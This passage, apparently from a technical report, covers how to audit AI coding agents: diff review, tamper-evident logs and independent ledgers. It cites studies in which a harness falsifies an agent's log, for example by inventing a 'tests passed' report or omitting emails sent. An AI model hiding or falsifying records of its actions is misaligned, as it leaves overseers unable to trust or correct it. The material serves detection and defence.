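Two changes that would each be correct alone can cause an error together. Suppose a sales table stores refunds as positive numbers and a summary wrongly adds them to the total. Storing refunds as negative numbers would fix this, and so would making the summary subtract them. With both fixes in place, the summary subtracts negative numbers, which adds the refunds to the total again. A reviewer who sees the fixes a week apart, each compared only with the version just before it, could reasonably approve both.

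It also helps to review a diff from the last fully checked version, which shows the two fixes side by side. This diff gets longer every week and leaves out anything the agent has undone, so it can't replace reviewing each change. Testing the combined result helps too. GitHub's merge queue, for example, tests each pull request together with the latest version of the codebase and the pull requests ahead of it, and merges it only if the required checks pass.

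The problem is worse when several agents, or an agent and a person, write to the same file at once. If two writers start from the same version and each saves the whole file, the second save erases the first writer's changes, which programmers call a lost update. The second writer's own diff doesn't show the loss, because its baseline is the version from before the first writer's work. *Aegis OS* (2026) reports a test in which three coding agents each changed a different part of one shared file, and only the last agent's feature survived. In ten further trials, two agents edited the same line. Writing directly to the shared file produced no conflict warnings, while a check before saving detected all ten conflicts.

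Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management*, built such a check around version numbers. Their system notes the version of every file an agent reads, and accepts a write only if

v_read(g) = v_now(g) for every file g the agent has read

If a file has changed since the agent last read it, the system rejects the agent's write and returns the current file, a diff of what has changed, and a list of other files that are out of date. Every accepted change is therefore made against the current version of the file, which makes its diff much easier to interpret.

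Liu and colleagues tested this check on 16 code repositories. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, agents using the check passed an average of 82.5% of tests, compared with 66.4% for a single agent and 63.8% for agents that worked in separate copies that were then merged. With the other two models, the check again beat separate copies, but a single agent scored slightly higher than both. Operators who don't need several agents can avoid the problem by using one.

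*AgentRoom* (2026) describes software that lets agents claim a file for themselves and merges simultaneous edits character by character. Merging keeps both agents' text but produces a version that neither wrote. Glodny found that even git sometimes places two additions one after the other, in arbitrary order, without reporting a conflict. Someone should therefore review or test the merged file itself.

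### Text and meaning

A text diff gives every changed line the same prominence. Changing "exclude" to "include" alters only two letters but changes the quarter's total, while moving a long function down the page fills the screen without changing what the program does. Renamed files cause similar trouble because git infers renames instead of recording them. It compares deleted files with new ones and, by default, looks for more than 50% of lines in common. If an agent renames a file and rewrites most of it, the reviewer sees a deleted file and what looks like a new one.

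Some tools compare the structure of programs instead. They parse each version into a tree of classes, functions and statements and report differences between the trees. *BDiff* (2025) cites evaluations in which the output of one such tool, GumTree, was often easier to understand than an ordinary diff. Comparing structure also makes it easier to follow code through many revisions. *Your Wish Is My Commit* (2026), a study of agents that reorganise code over several turns, used this approach because line counts can't show whether deleted code later reappears or whether an agent keeps editing the same function.

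Structural diff tools typically ignore changes to spaces and comments, according to *To Diff or Not to Diff?* (2026). Comments don't affect how a program runs, but they can affect how agents work on it. In Liu and colleagues' system, agents leave comments stating who wrote a piece of code and what it is for, and other agents rely on them. GitHub's option to hide changes in spacing is risky in Python, where indentation determines which lines belong to a condition. A reviewer can use a structural diff to find the changes that matter most, but should check the full text diff before approving.

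## Sealing the history: tamper-evident logs

Snapshots and diffs help a reviewer only if the reviewer can trust the files that contain them. Someone with the right permissions could delete the 10:05 copy of the sales table and the matching log lines, and the rest would look like the full history of a simpler run. A tamper-evident log makes such changes detectable.

The best argument for a tamper-evident log is that the operator doesn't have to interrupt the agent. If nobody can alter the history unnoticed, the agent can revise any of its earlier work, and a reviewer can decide weeks later which revisions to examine.

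Scientists have long kept tamper-evident records in laboratory notebooks. Haber and Stornetta (1991), in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, describe how a researcher makes dated entries in sequence on numbered, sewn-in pages and leaves none blank. A notary or manager may stamp the notebook regularly. The researcher can abandon an idea on the next page, but can't remove the old page without leaving traces. Digital files are easier to change, and a change may leave no mark on the disk. Haber and Stornetta therefore looked for a method that would protect the data itself, whatever medium it was on.

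### Hashes, chains and anchors

Their method uses a cryptographic hash function H, which turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. The widely used SHA-256 produces 32-byte hashes. H is easy to compute, but nobody can feasibly find a collision, meaning two different inputs x and x′ with H(x) = H(x′). Someone who has kept a file's hash can therefore check later whether another file is identical to the original, even if they never saw the original.

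A separate hash for each log entry would expose a changed entry but not a missing one. A hash chain covers both, because each hash also depends on the one before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the i-th entry, ‖ joins two pieces of data, and h₀ is a fixed starting value. In the sales run, e₁ records the removal of the 40 rows, e₂ the saving of the summary, and e₃ the return of the rows. If someone later edits e₁ to say that the agent only checked for duplicates, e₁ no longer matches h₁. Correcting h₁ creates a mismatch at h₂, and correcting h₂ creates one at h₃. Deleting an entry or swapping two entries also breaks the chain.

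But computing the hashes requires no secret, so anyone who controls the whole log can edit e₁ and then recompute h₁, h₂ and h₃. The new chain is as consistent as the old one, so a reviewer who sees only the log can't detect the edit. A hash chain on its own mainly protects against accidents and careless edits.

An anchor solves this problem. Suppose the harness sends h₃ to an outside auditor at 10:10. If anyone rewrites the log after that, the recomputed chain will end in a different value, and the auditor will notice when comparing it with h₃. Making the two values match would require a hash collision. The auditor needs to keep only 32 bytes and doesn't need to read the log until there is a dispute. A mismatch shows that something changed, but not what the original entry was, so somebody also has to keep a copy of the log.

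Anchors usually follow a schedule, as snapshots do, but unlike snapshots they cover everything the log recorded in between. An anchor at 11:00 covers every earlier entry, including the one from 10:02. The only risk from the delay is that someone could rewrite that entry before 11:00.

### Whom the log protects against

In 1991, Haber and Stornetta were worried about a dishonest time-stamping service. A client sends the hash of a document to the service and receives a signed certificate, but the service might help a client to back-date a patent claim. In their first solution, the n-th certificate is

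Cₙ = (n, tₙ, idₙ, yₙ; Lₙ), with Lₙ = (tₙ₋₁, idₙ₋₁, yₙ₋₁, H(Lₙ₋₁))

where tₙ is the time, idₙ identifies the client and yₙ is the hash of the document. Lₙ links the certificate to the previous one. The service can't insert a document into last month's sequence, because other clients already hold certificates that contain the real links. A sceptic can ask the next client to produce a certificate, then the client after that. What remains possible is a fake chain long enough to outlast the sceptic's patience.

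Their second solution has no central service. The document's hash determines which k clients must sign and date it, so the person submitting it can't choose accomplices. If a share ε of clients is dishonest, a forger would need to try about ε⁻ᵏ hashes before finding one that selects only dishonest clients. Even if 90% are dishonest, a forger who needs 500 signatures would have to try about 8 × 10²² hashes.

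A time stamp is evidence that a document existed by the stamped date. It doesn't show when somebody wrote it, which may have been years earlier.

According to Decentralized Thoughts' *the first blockchain or how to time stamp a digital document* (2020), the company Surety has used these ideas since 1995 and prints its current hash in the *New York Times*. The newspaper is a good anchor because nobody can recall and reprint every copy. In a later abstract, *Cryptographically Secure Digital Time-Stamping to Support Trust Management*, Haber and Stornetta write that security depends on one-way hash functions and on certain hash values remaining reliably available. An anchor is therefore useful only if people can find it during a dispute.

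Schneier and Kelsey (1999), in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, considered a computer that starts out sound and that an attacker later takes over. Their earlier conference paper, *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, explains the method. The computer begins with a secret key, A₀, which it shares with a trusted machine elsewhere. For each new entry it does the following:

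1. It extends the hash chain to cover the entry.
2. It uses the current key, Aⱼ, to compute an authentication code for the new end of the chain.
3. It hashes Aⱼ to get the next key, Aⱼ₊₁, and destroys Aⱼ.

An attacker who arrives after entry t finds only the key for entry t + 1. The hash function can't be run backwards to recover earlier keys, so the attacker can't forge earlier entries. The attacker can still delete them, but the trusted machine will detect the gap at the next contact.

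This method suits a harness that an agent or an intruder might take over partway through a run. It protects much less against an operator who controls the machine from the start, because it works only if the machine actually destroys its old keys. Schneier and Kelsey also point out that cryptography can't prevent deletion, only reveal it. Prevention requires a medium that nobody can overwrite, such as a write-once disk or paper. They mention that Cliff Stoll once attached a printer to a networked computer for this purpose.

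### Merkle trees

Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, trust the log's keeper even less. They assume that the keeper may be dishonest from the first entry, and that outside auditors, at least one of them honest, check the log regularly. These auditors need to know whether a particular entry is still in the log, and whether today's log extends yesterday's. With a hash chain, they have to work through all the entries in between. For a log of 80 million events, Crosby and Wallach estimate that proving that one random event is present could take 800 megabytes of data with a hash chain, while their own method needs three kilobytes.

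The method uses a Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs instead of in a line. For a log of eight entries, let L₁ to L₈ be the hashes of the individual entries. Then

A = H(L₁ ‖ L₂), B = H(L₃ ‖ L₄), C = H(L₅ ‖ L₆), D = H(L₇ ‖ L₈)

P = H(A ‖ B), Q = H(C ‖ D)

R = H(P ‖ Q)

R is the root, and it depends on all eight entries and their order. An operator can use it as the anchor. (Real systems add a different prefix before hashing an entry and before hashing a pair, so that nobody can pass off one as the other.)

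Suppose an auditor has the root R and wants to check that entry 3 is in the log. The keeper sends the entry and an inclusion proof, which consists of the three hashes L₄, A and Q. The auditor then computes:

1. L₃ from the entry itself
2. B = H(L₃ ‖ L₄)
3. P = H(A ‖ B)
4. R = H(P ‖ Q)

If the result matches the anchored root, entry 3 is in the log exactly as the auditor received it. The proof is 96 bytes, and the auditor doesn't need to see any other entry, which is useful when the log contains passwords or customer data.

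For a log of n entries, the proof needs at most log₂ n hashes, rounded up, so doubling the log adds only one hash. A million is slightly less than 2²⁰, so a proof for a log of a million entries needs at most 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each.

A consistency proof shows that a log has only grown. Suppose the log had six entries yesterday and the auditor kept its root, H(P ‖ C). Today it has eight entries and the root is R. The keeper sends P, C and D, and the auditor checks that H(P ‖ C) equals yesterday's root and that H(P ‖ H(C ‖ D)) equals R. If both match, the first six entries are unchanged. If someone had edited entry 3 overnight, P would be different and no proof could match both roots. For a million entries, a consistency proof needs at most 21 hashes.

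The best-known use of these proofs is for website certificates, which browsers rely on to check that they have reached the real site. If an authority issues a certificate to the wrong person, that person can impersonate the site. In *Certificate Transparency*, Laurie, Langley and Kasper (2013) proposed public append-only logs of all certificates, using essentially the same tree as Crosby and Wallach. A site's owner can find a bad certificate in the logs and have it revoked, though the logs don't stop an authority from issuing one. In *Merkle Tree Certificates*, O'Brien, Westerbaan and colleagues (2026) propose building the logging into the certificates.

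A log's keeper can still maintain two versions and show them to different people. Each version has its own root and valid proofs, so nobody notices until people who were shown different versions compare roots. The 2013 document treats this as easy to detect. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, the revised version by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, instead leaves methods of comparison to other work and advises treating each log as a trusted third party in the meantime.

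An operator with several customers could do the same thing, so customers should compare the roots they receive, or the operator should publish a single root where they can all see it. Crosby and Wallach also point out that tampering goes undetected if nobody audits the log, however good the cryptography is.

### Git's history and its movable branches

Coding agents already work with a hash-linked history because they use git. Each commit contains a hash that covers all the project's files, along with the hashes of the commits it builds on (Yelgundhalli, Zielinski and colleagues, 2025, *Rethinking Trust in Forge-Based Git Security*). Changing an old commit therefore changes its own hash and that of every commit after it.

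This also gives operators an easy way to seal snapshots that a tool such as AgentRewind stores as commits. If the operator sends the hash of the latest commit to an auditor after each run, the auditor can detect any later change to the snapshots that led up to it.

Without such an anchor, git's hashes don't show whether someone has replaced one history with another. A branch such as "main" is only a named pointer to a commit, and git lets users move it. *Building a Secure Software Supply Chain with GNU Guix* (2022) notes that these pointers are an exception to git's usual practice of storing things under their hashes. Suppose an agent makes three commits, which fix the refunds, undo that fix and add a decimals setting. It then builds a single commit on the original version and points the branch at that. Every hash in the new history is correct, and someone who downloads the project sees one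 commit, with no sign that the branch ever pointed to another.

Programmers often tidy their history like this for good reasons, and companies usually control it through the rules of a forge, a hosting site such as GitHub. But *gittuf a signed log for git refs* (2026) points out that the forge keeps both these rules and the log of changes to them in its own database. In the Gentoo incident of 2018, an attacker took over an administrator's account, and malicious code stayed at the tip of several projects' main branches for eight to ten hours. In 2025, an attacker with a leaked credential took a build tool used by about 23,000 repositories and moved almost all its version tags to one malicious commit.

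Yelgundhalli and colleagues developed gittuf to record which commits a repository's branches and tags have pointed to. It adds a second log, the Reference State Log, to the repository. Each time someone pushes to the shared repository, their software adds an entry with the name of the branch or tag, the commit it now points to and the hash of the previous entry, and signs it with that person's key. Other developers' software downloads the log, checks that no existing entries have been changed or removed, and checks each signature against a written policy. If a push replaces earlier history, the old entry stays in the log and a new signed entry can mark it as revoked. A reviewer can therefore see when the branch moved and whose key signed the entry.

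The forge can't easily deceive developers about this log. If it drops one developer's entry, that developer will notice the next time they download the log. To keep showing different versions to different groups, it would need the developers' signing keys. It could still serve an old copy, but Yelgundhalli and colleagues leave that attack out of scope because developers talk enough to notice it.

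The policy can also require several signatures. An operator could give an agent its own key for feature branches and require two people to approve any change to the main branch.

Yelgundhalli and colleagues tested gittuf on the repositories of git itself and of Kubernetes, a large system for managing servers. Gittuf increased storage by 0.7% to 3.6%. Checking branch rules for Kubernetes took less than a tenth of a second per push, and adding rules for individual files raised this to between 0.29 and 0.59 seconds. These delays are fine for daily use, but checking 1,000 pushes at once took almost seven minutes. OpenSSF's *From Sandbox to Incubating* reports that the foundation has since promoted gittuf from its "sandbox" stage to "incubating".

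For overseeing agents, gittuf's main limitation is that it records only pushes. If an agent rewrites its commits on its own machine and pushes only the final version, the log contains one ordinary entry. gittuf also assumes that everything before its installation was sound. And when someone merges a change through a forge's website, the forge has no key to sign the entry with. *gittuf a signed log for git refs* suggests that forges close this gap.

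### Agent Flight Recorder

Git covers files, but agents also query databases, call outside services and hand work to other agents. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, apply sealed logs to all of these actions. Their prototype, published in September 2026, intercepts each tool call and records eight fields. For the deletion at 10:02, these might be:

| Field | Content |
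|---|---|
| Intent | The tool call the model proposed, with its arguments |
| Policy evaluation | Which rules checked the call, their verdicts and the version of the policy |
| Human approval | Who approved the call, what they saw and when; empty if nobody did |
| Execution | The exact query that went to the database |
| Effects | The 40 deleted rows, or an error message |
| Context provenance | Which documents and earlier outputs the agent relied on, and whether the database was live |
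| Code provenance | Hashes of the agent's program, tools and add-ons |
| Delegation provenance | Which other agent requested the work, if any, and with what authority |

Separate fields for intent and execution let an investigator see whether the system ran what the model proposed. Bindschaedler and colleagues deliberately leave out the model's reasoning, arguing that it varies between models, that it raises privacy problems and that model providers may forbid customers to log it. An investigator would see that 40 rows went missing, but would have to look elsewhere for the agent's explanation that they were duplicates.

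The recorder writes each event in a standard binary format, so the same event always produces the same hash. It can encrypt the full content and store it separately, leaving only hashes and basic details in the sealed log. An auditor investigating three events then needs only the keys to those three.

The seal combines the methods described above. A hash chain links the events. The recorder also groups them into epochs, for example of 100 events each, and builds a Merkle tree for each epoch. If Mₜ is the Merkle root of epoch t, the epoch root is

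Rₜ = H(Mₜ ‖ Rₜ₋₁)

and for the first epoch, a string of zeros takes the place of Rₜ₋₁. Since each epoch root depends on the previous one, nobody can remove a whole epoch without breaking the sequence. The recorder anchors Rₜ on a public blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers maintain together. No event data goes there.

In the threat model, an attacker takes over the agent's computer at some point and then tries to edit, delete or reorder entries, or to show different people different histories (a fork). The guarantees also require at least one of three conditions: the anchors stay available and unchanged, the verifiers' keys and any outside monitoring remain secure, or a copy of the log exists on another machine.

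Bindschaedler and colleagues added the layers one at a time and tested each version on artificial workloads of up to 10,000 tool calls, with these results:

| Version | Median time per event | Bytes per event | Edits and deletions detected | Reorderings detected | Forks detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text log | 20.3 µs | 272 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Eight fields | 6.0 µs | 476 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
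| With hash chain | 48.2 µs | 477 | 90% | 100% | 0% |
| With Merkle trees | 48.8 µs | 512 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| With anchors | 47.6 µs | 512 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The full system takes about 48 microseconds per event, only 27 more than a plain log. At the end of each epoch it also prepares an anchor, which takes about 30 milliseconds but could happen in the background. On recordings of a real coding agent, the added time was about 14 microseconds per event, though that test covered only five runs and 38 events.

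The hash chain missed one position in ten, the last entry, because no later hash could reveal a change to it. The Merkle tree detected changes there because the recorder had already saved a hash of the last entry when it sealed the epoch. But the high detection rates without anchors apply only when someone alters an entry and leaves the rest of the log as it was. The fork test covers a writer who rebuilds the whole log, and only anchors helped there. I'd give that last column the most weight, because an operator who wants to hide something controls the whole log.

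The fields also made the log easier to search. In one simulated incident, a text search of the plain log for policy checks returned 79 matches, only one of which was relevant. A lookup by field returned only that match. Bindschaedler and colleagues designed both the incidents and the queries, so real investigations may benefit less.

### Choosing an anchor

Bindschaedler and colleagues project that anchoring 100,000 events in epochs of 100 would cost about $2.30 on a cheap network built on top of Ethereum, a large public blockchain. They measured the computation on a test network and multiplied it by assumed fees. On Ethereum itself, they put the cost at $6,885. Shorter epochs cost more but leave entries exposed for less time. At one event per second on the cheaper network, epochs of ten events would cost about $23 and expose an entry for at most about ten seconds, while epochs of 1,000 would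 cost 23 cents and expose it for up to 17 minutes.

They compare this with four alternatives:

| Method | Whom or what outsiders must trust | Who can verify the log | What the parties must agree on beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| No anchor | The operator | The operator | Not applicable |
| Signed root | The signing key | Anyone with the public key | Whose key to accept |
| Transparency log, as for website certificates | The log's keeper | Anyone with a proof | Which log to use |
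| Time-stamping authority | The authority | Anyone with its certificate | Which authority to use |
| Public blockchain | The blockchain's continued operation | Anyone with the event and a proof | Nothing |

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested only the blockchain, so this comparison is an analysis rather than an experiment. They recommend a blockchain only for a narrow set of cases. A company that audits itself can use a hash chain on write-once storage. Two companies that have already chosen an auditor may find a transparency log or a time-stamping authority cheaper and simpler. A blockchain makes sense when the parties to a dispute never agreed on anyone neutral, for example when one company's agent delegated a task to another's and the result caused harm. Even then, they need to know which blockchain account belongs to the recorder and have access to the events themselves. "Nothing" in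 the last row therefore applies only to where the anchors go.

For most operators, sending a root to the customer every few minutes would probably be enough, because the operator can't take the root back once it is sent. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) similarly points out that if an append-only log runs inside the operator's own systems, outsiders still have to trust the operator.

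A common scale for rating logs doesn't fully capture this. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, define four levels of integrity:

- Level 0: anyone can change entries without detection.
- Level 1: the log is append-only, but no hashes connect the entries.
- Level 2: a hash chain links the entries.
- Level 3: the operator's software also signs entries or batches of entries, so that outsiders can verify them without relying on the original system.

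The scale rates how the software builds a log, but not who controls it. A Level 2 log without an anchor offers little protection against its writer, who can recompute the chain. A Level 1 log on another company's server might offer more. Signatures have the same problem, because whoever holds the key can sign a new version. An auditor should therefore ask for the log's level and where the anchors and keys are kept.

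Only two of the approaches that Nian and colleagues surveyed kept tamper-evident records. Speed is not a good reason to go without them. Nian and colleagues report on Aegis, a program that checks every tool call against a policy before it runs and writes signed, hash-chained records. Over 1,000 calls, it added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of calls took no more than 23.1 milliseconds. This is much slower than Agent Flight Recorder because it includes the policy check and a request to a separate server, but it is still short compared with the one to 30 seconds a model typically takes to respond.

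### What a seal proves

If an entry matches its anchor, that exact entry existed by the time the anchor was made, and nobody has changed it since. Brömme distinguishes this from proof that the entry is true, that the right person wrote it, or that the software captured the event properly. If the agent removed 40 genuine sales and the log entry reads "removed 40 duplicates", the false entry will still match its anchor. So will a record that someone falsified before sealing it.

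A seal can't guarantee that entries are accurate if they were written after an attacker took over the computer, because the attacker can then log anything. Schneier and Kelsey state this limit, and Bindschaedler and colleagues adopt it. An agent that gained control of its own harness could do the same, whatever its intentions. Entries from before the takeover remain protected once an anchor covers them. More frequent anchors shorten the time that entries go unprotected, but an operator can also delay anchors, so someone outside should check that they arrive on time.

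The anchor doesn't contain the events, so if the operator loses the log and nobody else has a copy, the auditor can prove that a log existed but not what it contained. Keeping a copy elsewhere prevents this, although it can make it harder to meet legal duties to erase personal data.

The most serious gap is completeness, which Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude from their goals. Their recorder protects the events it receives, but it misses any action that takes another route. The chain of epochs would reveal a missing epoch, but nothing in the log would reveal an event that the recorder never captured. In Zhao's example of the agent that logs two of its three actions, sealing the log would make those two entries permanent, but the third action would still be missing.

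Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest a partial remedy as future work. The part of the harness that passes on tool calls could run in a protected area of the processor, which would issue a signed statement identifying the program running there. An outsider could then check that this program matched a published version that records every call. The program would still not record any action that bypassed it. Brömme proposes a monitor that checks for missing events, but it can work only where an independent source establishes which events to expect.

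## Having a second party write the record

If the sales run led to a dispute, the operator's main evidence would be a log that its own harness wrote. A seal could show that nobody had edited the log since, but the log would still be one party's account of its own conduct. Zhao points out that financial auditors trace transactions from independent sources, such as third-party confirmations, into a company's books, which can reveal a transaction the company never entered. There is normally no such independent source to check an agent's log against.

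A process outside the harness, called a second writer, can write the record. This process might be a mail gateway, a proxy between the harness and the model, or a program that monitors the operating system.

### Why a seal can't replace a second record

Zhao starts from claims that operators make about their agents, such as "a person approves every external email". Before such a claim can be checked, the operator has to specify the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records that would settle the claim and who writes them, and a rule for deciding whether the claim is "supported", "contradicted" or "undecidable".

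The proof assumes that the audited party, meaning the agent and the team that runs it, may omit actions from its log but never invents them. It also assumes that independent writers accurately record whatever passes through them and that the audited party can't alter their records. Zhao's lemma shows that the verdict must be "undecidable" whenever the records are consistent with the claim being either true or false.

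Suppose the auditor reads only the agent's log and hopes to conclude that a person approved every email. This can't work, for the following reason:

1. Take any world w in which the claim is true.
2. Let w′ be the same world with one more email, which nobody approved and which the agent leaves out of its log.
3. The claim is false in w′, but the log is the same as in w.
4. By the lemma, the verdict in w must be "undecidable".

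Since w could be any world in which the claim is true, the auditor can never safely return "supported", even if the agent has behaved perfectly. Signatures, hash chains and anchors don't change this. They depend only on the entries the audited party submits, which are the same in both worlds, so a seal that verifies in w also verifies in w′. A seal can therefore show that the submitted entries haven't been altered since they were sealed, but not that the record is complete.

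Disproving an agent's claim that every email it sent was approved takes less evidence than proving it. One email that certainly came from the agent and a complete approval log with no approval for that email are enough.

Zhao illustrates the problem with records invented for teaching. A firm's policy requires a person to approve each external email with an attachment before the agent sends it. The agent's signed, hash-chained log passes verification and lists three such emails, but the firm's mail gateway shows four from the agent's account, a discrepancy that verifying the log could not reveal. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that bypassed its log, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the same account. The approval log has no matching entry, but Zhao still classes the email as undecidable until another record, such as the gateway's identifier for the sending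 program, shows who sent it.

The proof also shows only the minimum an auditor needs. A gateway log can support the firm's claim only if every outgoing email must pass through the gateway.

### What harnesses leave out

Dai and colleagues audited sixteen frameworks, including Codex and Gemini CLI, for a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Thirteen had no such record. The other three had an append-only log that the harness itself wrote, in one case with a checksum. Two of those three rewrite or delete their session records in normal operation. A language model read the source code and had to cite a file and line for each verdict. A model from another company reached the same verdict on fifteen of the sixteen.

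Dai and colleagues then tested whether a seal would expose a harness that falsified its own log. They added a hash chain to the log of aider, a coding agent, and modified aider to falsify the log during the run. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model. In another 14 it added a paragraph the model never wrote, reporting that every test had passed. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs, because it covered exactly what the harness had written.

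Some harnesses save incomplete records even when no one tampers with them. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, accepts one tool call at a time. If a model sends several in one reply, SWE-agent rejects the reply and prompts the model for a single call, but saves neither the reply nor the rejection. It also leaves no record of the exchange when it rejects a call for containing an argument it doesn't accept. In 28 runs with GPT-5.5, 19 of the saved records lacked tool calls that the model had made, with 37 of 412 calls missing in total.

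This looks like a design oversight, and SWE-agent never carried out the refused calls. But a reviewer trying to understand why the model changed course would be missing part of the exchange, and nothing in the record would show that it was missing. Across 365 unaltered records, Dai and colleagues found 33 that would mislead a reader, who couldn't tell them from the sound ones. SWE-agent produced 31 of the 33.

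### What readers notice

To test whether a careful reader would spot a false or incomplete record, Dai and colleagues had five harnesses attempt fourteen software tasks twice each, which gave 140 runs. Each task contained a fault to fix. Eight tasks recreated failures from real products, and six came from SWE-bench Verified.

Three language models read the records and explained what had gone wrong in the software. They also read 115 pairs of records, each an original and a copy with one passage removed, changed or added. They saw the two versions in separate sessions and had to judge whether each had been altered. Twenty people did the same exercise, with three people judging each version.

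| Reader | Altered copies flagged | Unaltered originals flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| People, by majority | 37% | 10% |

Gemini flagged 85% of the altered copies, but it also flagged so many originals that it was no better than Claude at telling the two apart. Both flagged altered copies about 43 percentage points more often than originals. False alarms matter even more outside an experiment, where few records are likely to be false. If 10 records in 1,000 were altered, Claude's rates would produce about five correct alarms and 52 false ones.

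Dai and colleagues deliberately made these alterations hard to spot. They revised their method until a version of Claude, shown both copies side by side, could no longer pick the altered one significantly more often than chance. Clumsier changes would be easier to find, and stronger models may do better.

Omissions are harder for any reader to detect because the record may show no sign of them. When Dai and colleagues asked directly whether aider's records were faithful, Claude rejected 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply and 5 of 13 honest ones. DeepSeek rejected 8 of 14 with a missing reply and 11 of 14 honest ones. Both did much better with the invented paragraph about passing tests, which Claude flagged every time and DeepSeek flagged 11 times. But when asked only what had happened in the run, Claude quoted that paragraph as the agent's own report in all 14 cases.

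The models that read the records correctly identified the software fault in 74% to 91% of runs, compared with at most 17% when they had only the final code. They were much worse at judging their evidence. Dai and colleagues asked them to quote the passages behind their answers and to mark which quotations rested on more than the agent's own words. Claude marked 87% of its quotations this way, but a mechanical check found 69%. The figures were 96% and 41% for Gemini, and 94% and 48% for DeepSeek. Even the check's figures are on the high side, because they include tool outputs that only the harness had recorded.

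### A ledger outside the harness

Dai and colleagues' remedy relies on two things a harness can't avoid doing. It has to communicate with a model, and it has to act on its environment by running programs or changing files. They placed a recorder at each of these boundaries and called the combined record a ledger. It works as follows:

1. A proxy between the harness and the model logs every request and every reply.
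2. The sandbox logs every process that starts, the code it returns when it ends, and every file that changes.
3. Both recorders write to an append-only, hash-chained table outside the harness, and a public service time-stamps its latest entry.
4. Another process copies the harness's own record while the harness is writing it, which exposes any later edits.
5. After the run, a program splits the record into units, such as one message from the model, the arguments of one tool call, or one tool output, and looks for each unit in the ledger.

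Write L for the set of units in the ledger and R for the set in the harness's record. The program makes two comparisons:

omissions = L \ R

additions = R \ L

The first set contains everything in the ledger that is missing from the record. The second contains everything in the record that is missing from the ledger, including invented and changed passages. The program removes from the second set a few kinds of text that a harness legitimately writes itself, such as error notices. It exempts this text based on its position in the record, not its content.

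Suppose the harness's log of the sales run omitted the command that removed the 40 rows. The proxy would still have logged the model's request for that command, so the command would appear among the omissions. If the harness instead added a message in which the model claimed to have checked the rows for duplicates, that message would appear among the additions.

The program makes both comparisons without a model's judgement. This seems wise, because giving the model readers the ledger barely changed how often they identified the fault, and they mostly used it to quote the agent's own words.

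### How well the comparison worked

Dai and colleagues tested the method on one record at a time, as an auditor would have to use it:

| Records | Alterations reported | Unaltered records flagged for additions |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that aider falsified as it wrote | 28 of 28 | 0 of 28 |
| DeepSeek runs, five harnesses | 109 of 115 | 1 or 37 of 115 |
| GPT-5.5 runs, three harnesses | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
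| GPT-5.5 runs, the other two harnesses | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

The two false-alarm figures for the DeepSeek runs come from different lists of exemptions. With the exemptions that Dai and colleagues had named in advance, the program flagged 37 unaltered records, mostly for the harmless reason that the run had ended before the harness sent the last tool output back to the model. After reading the records, they added exemptions for this and a few other cases, which reduced the number to one. The lower figure therefore partly results from fitting the rules to the data.

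The GPT-5.5 runs are better evidence. Dai and colleagues published the rules and exemptions in their repository before the first run, and the program then flagged none of the 84 unaltered records from three harnesses for additions. It reported omissions in 15 of them, but those were SWE-agent's missing tool calls. To check that the rules weren't too lenient, Dai and colleagues also compared 199 unaltered records with ledgers from different runs, and the program flagged all of them.

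The count in the last row includes a later correction by Dai and colleagues, whose original scoring script couldn't properly read one harness's database. Without the correction, the count would be 47 of 56.

They also asked a model that knew the rules to add false passages that the program would miss. The original rules caught 65 of 100 attempts over two rounds. They changed one line of the rules after the first round, and the revised rules caught all 50 attempts in the second.

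The environment side of the ledger was also necessary. In one experiment, a modified harness reported failing tests as passing, both to the model and in its own record, so the model's side of the ledger contained the same false result. But the sandbox had logged the test program's exit code, which revealed the false reports in all 11 runs where they occurred, with no false alarms in 14 ordinary runs.

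The ledger also has gaps. If a tool's output never goes back to the model, the ledger contains the exit code of the program that produced it but not the text. The comparison does not check instructions that the harness writes itself, because there is no independent source to compare them with. Dai and colleagues tested only software tasks lasting at most seven minutes, with themselves as the operator. An agent that works for days on a company's live systems would be a much harder test.

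### Recording from the operating system

Dai and colleagues ran their agents in a purpose-built sandbox. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to collect similar evidence on an ordinary Linux machine without changing the agent. The system uses eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small, pre-checked programs inside the kernel. A program must send the kernel a request to start a process, open a file or connect to a network, so AgentSight can record these requests whichever harness the agent uses. It also copies messages to and from the model at the point where the machine encrypts or decrypts them.

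A busy computer produces many such events. AgentSight keeps only those from processes that the agent starts and their descendants. It then links each of the model's replies to the events that followed, using three clues: which process started which, whether the event came within a fraction of a second of the reply, and whether a file name, address or command from the reply appears in the event. A second language model then assesses the combined trace. Even after linking, a team of six coding agents produced 3,153 events, so a person could hardly read them all.

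The kernel's events don't show why the agent did something. For example, a process that writes a file of sales figures looks the same whether the agent has removed duplicates or hidden bad results. Zheng and colleagues call this the "semantic gap". Adding the model's messages helps, because they contain the user's request and the agent's explanation, but that explanation may be wrong.

The links may also be wrong. Wong and Chen (2026), in *ExecWeave*, point out that when several agents run similar commands at once, matching by time can attribute one agent's action to another. They argue that a false attribution can do more damage than an "unknown". Their system links a command to a process only if exactly one observed process fits, and it marks the link as an inference. In their tests, it correctly made no link when several observed processes fit, but it could still make a false link when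 the real process was missing from the evidence.

### Following changes through files

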